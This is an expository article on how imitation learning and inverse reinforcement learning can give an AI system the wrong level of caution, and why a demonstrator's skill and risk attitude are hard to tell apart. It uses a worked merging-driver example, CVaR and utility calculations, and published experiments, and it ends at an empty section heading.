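# Learning from experts whose risk attitude differs from the one we want

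## Demonstrations, skill and risk attitude

Imitation learning trains an AI system on recordings of a person or machine that can already do the task. Engineers use it for robots and self-driving cars, often because demonstrating a task is easier than defining mathematically what counts as doing it well. The recordings reflect both the demonstrators' skill and their willingness to take risks, which may have suited their own abilities and circumstances but may not suit the system's.

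In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) asked ten people in a driving simulator to follow a lead car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car randomly carried on as before, sped up, slowed down or changed lanes, and all ten participants faced the same sequence of moves. One participant stayed about six car-lengths behind on average, and another about three. A system trained on the first person's driving would keep a much larger gap than one trained on the second's. The right gap for an automated car depends on how fast it can brake, how well it can detect trouble ahead and how bad a collision would be, and a recording of someone else's driving contains none of that information.

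### Copying actions and inferring goals

The demonstrator, or expert, is the person or system whose recorded behaviour is used for training. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. They add that imitation learning usually aims to reproduce what the expert does, with exceptions that try to surpass the expert.

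Behaviour cloning is the simplest form, and it treats imitation as a prediction problem. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, lay out the procedure: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model, define a loss that measures how far the model's actions fall from the expert's, and adjust the model to make the loss small. For policies that give probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) states the loss that engineers minimise. In slightly simplified notation it is

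L(θ) = −E( log π(a | s; θ) )

Here s is the situation, a is the action the expert took in it, π(a | s; θ) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that action, and E is the average over the recorded data. The loss falls as the model gives the expert's actions higher probability. The formula does not include outcomes, so a lucky gamble and a sound decision count equally.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a goal from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, with higher numbers for better ones; a cost function does the same with the sign reversed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a system to maximise the inferred reward.

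Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. With behaviour cloning, the robot would learn to turn right at a certain junction because the expert did, and it could fail at a junction the expert never visited. With IRL, it could infer that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, and use this to plan new routes. IRL also suits a learner whose body or abilities differ from the expert's, because the learner may need different actions to reach the same goal. But as Ng and Russell already stressed, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, so even unlimited data may not single one out.

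### What separates skill from risk attitude

Each run of a task ends with a total, the sum of all the rewards or costs along the way. When chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different totals on different runs. The policy's return distribution gives the probability of each possible total. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, compute each probability by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences of events that lead to that total.

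Skill concerns which return distributions an agent can achieve. A driver with quick reactions can enter a gap in traffic with a lower chance of crashing than a slow driver can, regardless of how either feels about danger. Risk attitude concerns which of the achievable distributions the agent chooses, and in particular how much average performance it will give up to make bad outcomes rarer. *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style* makes a similar distinction between driving skill and driving style, "a habitual way of driving", and treats both as stable features that vary from person to person. Style covers more than risk, but it includes the distance a driver habitually leaves to the car ahead.

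The designers of a system may value the experts' skill but want the system to have a different attitude to risk. The target risk attitude is the one the system ought to have. We need a way to write down both this attitude and the experts' before we can compare them.

### Three ways to write down a risk attitude

A driver can merge into traffic now or wait. Merging saves 20 seconds unless it causes a crash, which we assume happens in 1 of every 1,000 merges by this driver. If we assign a cost of −20 to a successful merge, 10,000 to a crash and 0 to waiting, then the return distribution for merging is −20 with probability 0.999 and 10,000 with probability 0.001. For waiting, it is 0 with certainty.

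The plainest rule is the expected value, which weights each possible cost z by its probability p(z):

E(Z) = Σ p(z) × z = 0.999 × (−20) + 0.001 × 10,000 = −9.98

Z is the uncertain cost. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only the expected cost, will merge because −9.98 is lower than 0. It treats a certain cost of 10 the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of a cost of 10,000, since both have an expected cost of 10.

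A utility function turns each total into a value before the averaging. Write G for the total reward, which is −Z, and U for a rising curve. The agent then picks the policy with the highest

E( U(G) ) = Σ p(g) × U(g)

The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line, risk-averse if U is concave (flattening as rewards grow), and risk-seeking if U is convex. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give an example in which the agent chooses between a sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, so a risk-neutral agent takes it. If U is the square root, the sure reward scores 2.24 and the gamble scores 1.66 on average, so the agent takes the sure reward.

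Suppose a driver at the merge counts gains at face value and losses double. This utility curve is concave, with a kink at zero. The expected utility of merging is 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 20,000 = −0.02, just below the 0 from waiting, so the driver waits. A driver who counts losses at half their size is risk-seeking, and would still merge if the crash chance rose to 1 in 300, when a risk-neutral driver would wait. Risk attitude doesn't matter when outcomes are certain, because every rising utility curve ranks them in the same order. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in a world without chance, the utility function has no effect on which policies are best.

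The third rule, conditional value at risk (CVaR), looks only at the bad end of the distribution. It is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. For smoothly spread costs, Singh and colleagues write it as

CVaR(Z; α) = E( Z | Z ≥ v )

where v is the cut-off that separates the worst share α from the rest. With α = 1 every outcome counts and CVaR equals the expected value. As α shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches a pure worst-case judgement.

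This formula goes wrong at the merge. Take α = 1%. Crashes make up only 0.1% of outcomes, so the worst 1% has to include some ordinary merges as well. The cut-off v is therefore −20, every outcome is at least −20, and the formula returns the average over everything, −9.98, as though the driver were risk-neutral. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, warn that the definition does not work for distributions with such lumps of probability, and turn to a formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev that works for any. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) gives the version for costs. With α as the bad share (both of these papers use the letter for the remaining good share), it reads

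CVaR(Z; α) = min over ν of ( ν + (1/α) × E( max(Z − ν, 0) ) )

The minimum is at ν = −20, where the value is −20 + 100 × 0.001 × 10,020 = 982. Averaging the worst 1% of outcomes directly gives the same result. They consist of the 0.1% that are crashes and 0.9% that are ordinary merges, so their average is (0.001 × 10,000 + 0.009 × (−20)) / 0.01 = 982. Waiting has a CVaR of 0, so a driver who minimises CVaR at this level waits. The driver makes the same choice for any α below about one half.

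CVaR is a coherent risk measure. Each coherent risk measure equals the worst-case average over some set of probability distributions, called its risk envelope.

The driver who merges and the driver who waits may have the same car and the same reactions, and both face a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash if they merge. They are equally skilled and differ only in how they rank the two return distributions available to both.

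Strictly speaking, risk means uncertainty with known odds, as in a draw from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls, while ambiguity means uncertainty with unknown odds, as in a draw from an urn of 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, most people prefer the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. Singh and colleagues explain that no utility function over the prizes can reproduce this pattern.

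### The risk-neutral assumption in standard IRL

Most IRL methods assume that the expert is risk-neutral. This observation is the starting point for Singh and colleagues, for Lazzati and Metelli, and for *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023). The assumption is common largely because it is convenient. An expected total splits into the reward for the next step plus the expected total after it, and the standard algorithms for finding good policies rely on that split. The split also means that the best action depends only on the present situation. A utility function removes this simplicity. Lazzati and Metelli imagine a choice between a sure 50 euros and a gamble that pays 150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already received 1,000 euros at an earlier stage, and to take the sure 50 if they have received nothing.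 The present choice is the same in both cases, so a model of the expert based only on the present situation cannot describe this behavior.

Many IRL methods also write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as time saved and number of collisions. Gammelli and colleagues show that the value of a policy then depends only on the average amount of each feature it produces. One classic method looks for a policy whose averages match the expert's. Two policies with the same averages therefore look equally good, even if their spreads are very different.

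An analyst who assumes that an expert is risk-neutral can misjudge the goal of a cautious one. Suppose the analyst sees the driver who minimises CVaR at 1% wait, and wants to infer C, the cost this driver puts on a crash. The analyst knows that merging would save 20 seconds and crash 1 time in 1,000. A risk-neutral driver would wait only if 0.001 × C were at least 0.999 × 20, so the analyst concludes that C is at least 19,980. The true figure is 10,000, and the estimate is too high because the analyst has mistaken the driver's caution for a greater dislike of crashes.

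The inflated value of C explains the choice it was inferred from but can mispredict the next one. If the chance of a crash drops to 1 in 10,000, merging has an expected cost of −18 with C at 19,980, so the analyst predicts that the driver will merge. But the driver's actual CVaR for merging is still about 80, so the driver waits again. To fit both choices, the analyst would have to raise C to at least 199,980, twenty times its true value.

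Skalse and Abate show more generally that, for any fixed rule of behaviour that depends only on the current situation, some reward function makes that rule optimal. They also show that no standard reward function ranks all policies as a curved utility of the total reward would. An IRL method can therefore often find a reward that fits what a cautious expert did but may still misjudge the options the expert passed over. Risk attitude is one of many ways a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model of behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses mathematically how large such departures can be before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

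The driving experiment shows the effect in human data, though unevenly. Singh and colleagues fitted two models to each participant, one that assumed risk neutrality and one that could infer any of a broad class of risk attitudes. Both described the driver's goal by weights that sum to one. For one cautious participant, the weight on getting too close rose from 0.07 in the risk-sensitive fit to 0.19 in the risk-neutral fit, and the weight on lagging behind fell from 0.64 to 0.23. The driver therefore appears to care rather little about keeping up under the risk-neutral fit, but to care a great deal about it and be unsure what the lead car will do under the risk-sensitive fit.

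For the participant who stayed six car-lengths back, however, the two models inferred similar weights, and the main difference was that the risk-neutral model predicted that person's driving less well. So a risk-neutral model sometimes fails to capture a driver's caution rather than including it in the inferred goal. The comparison can show how much the inferred goal depends on the assumption about risk. But the drivers' true weights are unknown, so the risk-sensitive model's better predictions are only indirect evidence that its weights are correct.

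## How imitation gives a system the wrong level of caution

Behaviour cloning avoids the analyst's mistake of reading caution as a dislike of crashes, because the system only predicts what the expert would do. It can still make the system too bold or too timid in five main ways. The system may copy an attitude it should not have. It may lack the expert's skill, or the expert's information. The expert may have had different things at stake. The recordings may come from several experts who disagree about how much risk to take.

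The merging driver can illustrate all of these. As before, a successful merge has a cost of −20, a crash costs 10,000 and waiting costs 0. If p is the chance of a crash, merging and waiting are equally good for a risk-neutral driver when

p × 10,000 = (1 − p) × 20

which gives p = 20/10,020, or about 1 in 501. The driver should merge if a crash is less likely than this and wait if it is more likely.

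### Copying the attitude itself

The driver who counts losses at half their size merges even when the chance of a crash is 1 in 300, and a system that clones this driver will tend to merge into similar gaps. If the system controls the car exactly as well as the driver, sees the same things and faces the same gains and losses, it loses 13.4 on average with each such merge, so it should wait if its designers want it to be risk-neutral. Cloning the driver who minimises CVaR causes the opposite error. The system waits even when the chance of a crash is only 1 in 1,000, and gives up an average gain of 9.98.

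Imitation copies attitudes well enough that some engineers use it for that purpose. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, trained one policy on demonstrations of aggressive driving and another on demonstrations of timid driving. They chose imitation because it is hard to write a reward function that matches how an aggressive person drives. They suggest thinking of each driver as maximising

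α × (reward for efficiency) + (2 − α) × (reward for safety)

The parameter α measures how much a driver cares about speed relative to safety. It equals 1 in the true reward for the task, and is higher for aggressive drivers and lower for timid ones. It does not measure risk attitude in the strict sense, which is how a driver treats the spread of outcomes. But a difference in either trait can produce the same driving, and a system that clones the driving will reproduce it whatever the cause.

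### The skill gap

Now suppose that the expert is risk-neutral, that the designers want a risk-neutral system, and that the expert crashes in 1 of every 1,000 merges. The expert is right to merge. The system, however, brakes later and steers less precisely, and would crash in 1 of every 200. If it copies the merge, its expected cost is

0.995 × (−20) + 0.005 × 10,000 = 30.1

Even a risk-neutral system should therefore wait. The expert's narrow margin was safe only with the expert's control of the car.

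IRL handles this better than behaviour cloning, because a system with the right reward function can combine it with its own chance of crashing and calculate that it should wait.

Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, measured how the skill gap between an expert and a learner can grow as a task gets harder. In their simulation, a humanoid robot picks up a small parcel, turns it and slides it into a holder with 10 millimetres to spare on each side. They trained a neural network on 297 successful runs by the expert, a scripted controller, at speeds from half to twice normal, then tested both from the same 100 starting positions. At normal speed, both succeeded every time. At one and a half times normal speed, the expert succeeded 99 times and the learner 91. At double speed, the expert succeeded 84 times and the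 learner 53. Most of the learner's failures were misaligned insertions.

By these figures, a sensible speed for the expert can be a poor one for the learner. Doubling the speed shortens the cycle from 14.1 to 10.2 seconds. If fixing a failed insertion takes 15 seconds, the expert averages 10.2 + 0.16 × 15 = 12.6 seconds at double speed and should work fast, while the learner averages 10.2 + 0.47 × 15 = 17.3 seconds and should keep to the normal speed. The researchers set the speed in the experiment, so the learner never had to choose, and the results come from a single simulated task.

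One reason for the gap is that skilled people rarely get into trouble, so recordings of them contain few examples of recovery. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Demo Makes Poor Teacher*, studied this with a real two-armed robot that people controlled remotely. Fluent operators moved quickly towards the target and made the final adjustment so fast that, in one task, it took up only about 10% of the recorded frames. The researchers then asked operators to slow down near contact, make small corrections, and sometimes approach slightly off-centre before recovering. On the two hardest tasks, putting a coin into a safe and opening a lock, the trained robot's success rate rose from 10.0% to 36.7% (3 and 11 successes in 30 trials each), with 100 demonstrations per task in both cases. With so few trials, the size of the gain is uncertain. Giving more weight to the critical moments in the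 fluent recordings raised success only to 20.0%, probably because it added no new examples of recovery.

In theory, a learner may also be unable to copy an expert safely. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) considers a learner that does not know its dynamics, meaning how its actions change the situation. The learner could be in either of two systems, and it has too little data to tell which. Each system has its own expert, whose policy keeps that system stable but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would imitate the expert poorly. A learner that imitates closely will destabilise one of the two systems, and its small errors will then grow exponentially.

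### Demonstrators with different bodies

The skill gap is easiest to see when the demonstrator and the learner have different bodies. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) gives the example of a human expert and a robot, and notes that the learner may be unable to follow some demonstrations. One response is to score each demonstration by how useful it is to the learner and train more often on those that score high.

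Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, scored each demonstration by multiplying a feasibility score by an optimality score. For feasibility, they trained a model on the learner's random movements to predict which action leads from one state to the next. They used this model to make the learner retrace the demonstration, and lowered the score the further the learner strayed from the recorded path. For optimality, they compared the demonstration's total reward with the best total achieved from a similar starting point.

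The combined score led to higher returns than the rival methods in all five test environments, each with 1,000 demonstrations. In one, a robot arm restricted to three joints had to get past an obstacle. Only 1% of the demonstrations were good ones from the same restricted arm. Another 49.5% were poor ones from that arm, and 49.5% were good ones from an arm with seven joints, which could take paths that the restricted arm could not. In a driving task, the demonstrations came from cars with different fixed speeds.

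In a follow-up, *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to measure feasibility. They trained the learner to follow each demonstration as closely as it could, and scored the demonstration by how close the learner got. In one test, the learner was a simulated two-jointed swimmer whose back joint could bend only 10°. It learned from 50 demonstrations by each of two similar swimmers, with back-joint limits of 12° and 20°, and 500 by each of two very different ones. The new score gave the highest average return in all four simulated environments, although in two of them its lead over the earlier feasibility score was not statistically significant. The new score also did clearly better than the earlier one on a real robot arm that had to place a book on a shelf.

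Both scores measure whether the learner can follow a path, not whether it can do so safely. Cao and Sadigh count a step as feasible if some action gives it any chance of happening. The less skilled car in the merging example completes 199 of every 200 merges, so it would usually retrace a recorded merge successfully. The recording also shows the full gain of 20 seconds, because the expert did not crash. The merge would therefore tend to score well on both counts, even though the car should wait.

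### The information gap

An expert who knows something the learner cannot see has no need to check or wait, so the recordings contain no examples of either. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's.

Their example has N doors. The first is locked with a code that never changes, and opening it earns 1. The others are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, hides a reward of 2, and each of the rest hides a penalty of 2. The expert knows which door has the reward and opens it at once. The learner sees only that the expert opens unlocked doors, each about equally often, so it learns to pick one at random. Its average return is

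2 × 1/(N − 1) − 2 × (N − 2)/(N − 1) = −2 × (N − 3)/(N − 1)

With four doors this is about −0.67. The best policy without the expert's knowledge is to learn the code and open the locked door for a guaranteed reward of 1, but the expert never demonstrates this. In the experiment, pure imitation scored −0.59. Pure reinforcement learning scored 0 because it did not find the code.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general result behind the example. If o is what the learner observes and s is the full situation, perfect imitation produces the policy

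π(learner; o) = E( π(expert; s) | o )

When several situations look the same to the learner, it learns to imitate the average of what the expert does in them. That average can be a bad policy even if the expert is right in each situation.

The same can happen at the merge. Suppose 1 in every 100 gaps contains a car that the expert can see but the system cannot. The expert waits when the car is there and otherwise merges safely. The system learns to merge 99% of the time, whether or not the car is there. If merging with the car present always causes a crash, each merge has an expected cost of 0.99 × (−20) + 0.01 × 10,000 = 80.2, so waiting would be better. Spending two seconds looking for the hidden car, which the expert had no reason to do, would be better still, with an expected cost of 2 + 0.99 × (−20) = −17.8.

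Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found this problem in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Engineers often train a driving system there by copying a rule-based expert that reads the exact position and speed of every vehicle from the simulator. Such an expert can brake for a pedestrian hidden from the system's cameras, or pass another car with very little room. The researchers rewrote the expert to ignore road users outside the camera view, brake near visible hazards, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning. They then trained the same model on the same amount of data from each expert. Switching to the new expert raised the model's driving score (the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction) from 22.5 to 34.1 on a test with routes of about two kilometres, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on a test with short routes.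 The new expert drove about as well as the old one, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to copy. The researchers changed both what the expert could see and how cautiously it drove, so we can't tell how much each change contributed.

Language models show a similar effect when they learn from a teacher that has seen the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" in a model's solutions to mathematics problems. The average fell from 182.5 per solution to 8.8 when the model could see a full worked solution. Training the model on 800 correct solutions written with the answer in view lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics contest from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training it on 800 correct solutions written without the answer lowered the score only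 to 51.0%. The model had copied a style of reasoning that works only for someone who already knows the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, similarly describe models that copy their teacher's confidence without having its evidence.

### The stakes gap

Experts respond to the consequences they face themselves. A driver whose insurer pays half the cost of a crash faces 5,000 instead of 10,000. With a crash chance of 1 in 300, merging has an expected cost of −3.3 for this driver, so even a risk-neutral driver would merge. If the system's designers count the whole cost of a crash, the same merge has an expected cost of 13.4. A recording of this driver would look the same as one of the risk-seeking driver above.

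Some stakes make experts more cautious. A doctor who fears being sued may order a test that does the patient little good, and a football coach whose job is in danger may prefer the play that is easiest to justify afterwards. Competition can make experts less cautious. A racing driver who is second on the last lap and cares only about winning has little to lose by trying a dangerous overtaking move. A delivery robot trained on that driver's manoeuvres would take the same risks even though it isn't racing.

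Even perfect IRL wouldn't solve this problem. It would correctly infer that the insured driver puts a cost of 5,000 on a crash, and the system would then pursue the driver's goal instead of its designers'. Cao and Sadigh assume that the demonstrator and the learner share the same reward, so their scores don't help either.

### Pooled demonstrators

Large sets of recordings usually come from many people, some bolder than others. What the system learns from this mixture depends on the training method.

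Suppose a bold driver speeds up by 2 metres per second squared to pull in ahead of another car, and a cautious driver slows down by the same amount to pull in behind it. If the policy outputs one number, and training minimises the squared distance to the recorded actions, the best output is their average, 0. The system then keeps its speed and stays level with the other car, which neither driver would do. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes this as a weakness of ordinary cloning for driving, and uses a method that can generate several actions for the same situation.

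These methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) analyse policies that turn random noise into actions. If a small change in the noise can produce only a small change in the action, a policy that covers several widely separated actions must also produce some that lie between them. To avoid this, the policy must jump abruptly from one action to another as the noise changes.

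Even a policy that represents both drivers perfectly may switch between them. Suppose half of the recorded decisions at a certain kind of gap are merges and half are waits, and the system can't tell which driver to follow. It will merge with probability one half at each such gap. The cautious driver would let five of these gaps in a row go by, but the system will wait through all five only about 3% of the time. It could also begin a merge like the bold driver and then brake halfway like the cautious one. A model that takes its own recent actions into account may keep to one style for longer.

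Switching at random between styles can occasionally be better than keeping to either one. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues prove that this holds if keeping to any one style is almost as bad as the worst possible sequence of styles. This condition is very demanding. With two styles and ten decisions, it requires each style alone to be within about a thousandth of the way from the worst sequence to the best. They also give an example in which the true reward lies between those of the two drivers, but no fixed rate of random switching does better than keeping to one style. Their system kept the aggressive and timid policies separate and used reinforcement learning to choose between them as the situation changed, with penalties for delay and collisions. In their simulations, this was faster and safer than either policy alone or a random mixture.

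### What more data, better sensors and practice can fix

With unlimited data, a cloned policy approaches the average of what the demonstrators did in each situation the system can recognise. That average reflects their attitudes to risk, skill, hidden knowledge and stakes. More recordings of the same kind make the estimate of the average more accurate, but they don't move the average closer to what the system should do.

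More data can still make the system more skilled. When Enwerem and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 50 to 100 and then to 297, the learner's success rate at normal speed rose from 27% to 44% and then to 100%. But at double speed it went from 46% to 44% and then to 53%, far below the expert's 84%. Extra data can also make results worse. When Cao, Hao and colleagues added demonstrations from the agents least like the learner, returns fell for every method, including their own.

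Better sensors can close the information gap if they detect what the expert saw. Nguyen and colleagues compared sets of sensors on a later version of their driving model. The model scored 43 on the longer routes with cameras alone and 54 when a laser scanner and radar were added. Better sensors can also narrow a skill gap caused by poor perception, as when a car brakes late because it detects hazards late.

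If the learner can't have the expert's information, engineers can withhold it from the expert too, as Nguyen and colleagues did. *RAIL* (2026) describes a way to do this for experts trained by reinforcement learning, in which the expert learns to act only on information that the learner can also obtain. The expert has to change because, as *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, training the learner alone cannot remove the mismatch when a teacher's choices depend on information hidden from the learner.

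Practice is the natural remedy for a skill gap. If the car in the merging example practises until it crashes in fewer than 1 of every 501 merges, copying a risk-neutral expert's merge becomes the right decision. Practice can also teach a system to check for things that the expert already knew. Weihs and colleagues trained a second copy of the learner by imitation alone and compared it with the expert. Where the two agreed, the main learner imitated the expert, and where they differed, it relied mostly on trial and error with rewards. This method taught the main learner to open the locked door and get the full score of 1. It needs a reward signal, though, and trial and error on a real motorway would cause crashes.

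Better sensors and more practice at control don't change the risk attitude a system has copied or the stakes behind the expert's choices. Training the system with rewards can change both, but the result depends on what the designers reward. A system trained to maximise its average reward will become risk-neutral about that reward, whether or not it should be. If the recordings come from several people, labelling each one with the person who made it would let the system keep to a single style, but someone would still have to choose which one.

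## Why skill and risk attitude are hard to tell apart in behaviour

Recordings often don't show whether a driver is skilled or merely bold, because a skilled, cautious driver and a less skilled, bolder one can do exactly the same things. This makes it harder to choose which driver a system should follow.

Suppose Ana and Ben reach the merge described earlier, where a successful merge costs −20, a crash costs 10,000 and waiting costs 0. Ana is risk-neutral and crashes in 1 in 1,000 merges. Ben crashes in 1 in 10,000, but he is cautious and minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes. Ana scores the merge by its expected cost, which is again −9.98.

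Ben's worst 10% consists of the 0.01% of merges that end in a crash and 9.99% that go normally, so he scores the merge at

(0.0001 × 10,000 + 0.0999 × (−20)) / 0.1 = −9.98

Both scores are below 0, so both drivers merge.

The match holds however much time a merge saves and however high the cost of a crash. When a crash is the only bad outcome and its probability p is at most α, CVaR equals the expected cost with p/α in place of p. Ben therefore treats every merge as Ana would treat one with ten times his crash chance. If his crash chance is a tenth of hers at every gap, they will always make the same choice. An analyst who sees only their decisions can't tell the two apart, even with unlimited recordings.

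The difference between Ana's and Ben's attitudes matters once a system adopts one of them. Suppose the system crashes in 1 of every 1,000 merges. With Ana's attitude, it scores the merge at −9.98 and proceeds. With Ben's, it scores the merge at (0.001 × 10,000 + 0.099 × (−20)) / 0.1 = 80.2 and waits.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Ana and Ben at least want the same things. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone doesn't establish even that much. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a rule that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's rationality and biases, including any attitude to risk. They let the analyst know the environment and the agent's policy π perfectly, which means that further observation has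 nothing to add. The analyst then looks for pairs that satisfy

p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns the same policy for every reward function. A driver who merges may therefore want to save time, may want to crash but fail to, or may want nothing.

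Because of this ambiguity, a system that acts on the inferred reward could perform badly. Its regret is the expected reward it loses by not following the best policy for the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. Behaviour excludes no reward function, so this one could be the true one.

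One might hope to discard the absurd explanations because they are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this hope with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

- The planner always returns the observed policy, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
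- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These degenerate pairs are close to the shortest that fit the behaviour. Each needs only the shortest program for the policy and a few extra lines. No pair that fits can be much shorter than that program, because running the pair's planner on its reward also produces the policy.

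Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't settle whether the agent wants something or its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R, and its description is longer by only two minus signs. A driver who competently tries to save time and avoid crashes is therefore about as simple to describe as one who wants to lose time and crash but always acts against those goals. These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. In a sufficiently contrived language, any chosen pair of planner and reward could have the shortest description.

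The last step of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. They point out that a realistic planner has to specify each human bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the planner would have to specify why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so the reasonable pair seems to contain information that is absent from the behaviour. They also note that people have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

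These considerations don't rule out that a reasonable pair, even a very complex one, may be part of the shortest program for the behaviour. If people pursue goals with a biased planner, a program that imitates them might have to contain both the goals and the planner. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, since it needs that program plus a few lines. The same reasoning also seems to count against simplicity as a guide to the laws of nature, because one could split the history of the universe into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

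There are two answers to this. First, a human brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function, whereas physics may really consist of simple laws acting on a starting state. The shortest program for human behaviour might then not divide into a goal and a planner. Second, even if the reasonable pair is the shortest, the reversed pair is only a few symbols longer, so we can't confidently choose between them by simplicity.

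Analysts dismiss the idea that the driver wants to crash because they know what people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann call such background knowledge "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these assumptions from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives. But these shared assumptions don't help with Ana and Ben, who have the same ordinary goal and both plan sensibly, so an analyst needs a narrower assumption or another kind of data.

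### A known goal still leaves the risk attitude open

Lazzati and Metelli make much stronger assumptions. Their analyst knows the expert's reward function and the probabilities in the environment, and knows that the expert picks the policy with the highest expected utility, so the analyst only has to infer the utility function U.

If someone takes the sure 5 in the earlier choice between a sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, the analyst learns only that U(5) is at least 0.5, on a scale where U(0) = 0 and U(11) = 1. The square-root curve fits, with U(5) = 0.67. So does a curve that rises in a straight line to 0.51 at a reward of 5, and then in a slightly flatter line to 1 at 11. Both curves are concave, so both describe a risk-averse person.

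The two curves lead to different choices once the odds change. If the chance of winning 11 rises to 60%, the person with the square-root curve still takes the sure 5, and the other person gambles. The same happens if the odds stay even and the sure reward drops to 4, which is worth 0.60 on the first curve and 0.41 on the second. The first person still takes the sure reward, and the second gambles. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit everything an expert does in one environment and yet share no best policy once the probabilities or the rewards change.

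Choosing the wrong curve can cause significant errors even in the original environment. Lazzati and Metelli measure utility on a scale from 0 to the number of steps in the task. They construct a case in which a policy is arbitrarily close to optimal under one curve that fits the expert's behaviour but at least 1 below optimal under another. In a second case, the same policy's values under two fitting curves differ by 1. They note that a system that only has to repeat the expert's behaviour in the same environment can avoid the problem by cloning that behaviour without inferring a utility function.

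Observing the expert in more environments narrows the possibilities. Suppose we vary the chance of winning 11 until the person is indifferent between the gamble and the sure 5. If this happens at 67%, then U(5) = 0.67. Repeating this with other sure amounts traces out the whole utility curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove a general version: if the analyst knows all the expert's best deterministic policies for every possible set of probabilities and rewards, only one utility function fits. The result holds for tasks with at least three states, two actions and two steps. No real collection of recordings comes close to this, and their algorithms for limited data find a utility function that roughly fits.

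Observing the expert in more environments helps here because the analyst already knows how the expert decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner can be anything, so observing the agent in more tasks need not remove the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli also leave open the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility function together, which most recordings require.

To read U(5) off a gamble, the analyst must also know the odds the person faces, and at the merge those odds depend on the driver's skill. An analyst who assumes every driver has Ana's chance of crashing will see Ben merge exactly when a risk-neutral driver with that chance would, and will conclude that he is risk-neutral. Observing him at more gaps, with crashes of varying severity, will only make the analyst more confident in this mistake.

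### Beliefs and preferences can stand in for each other

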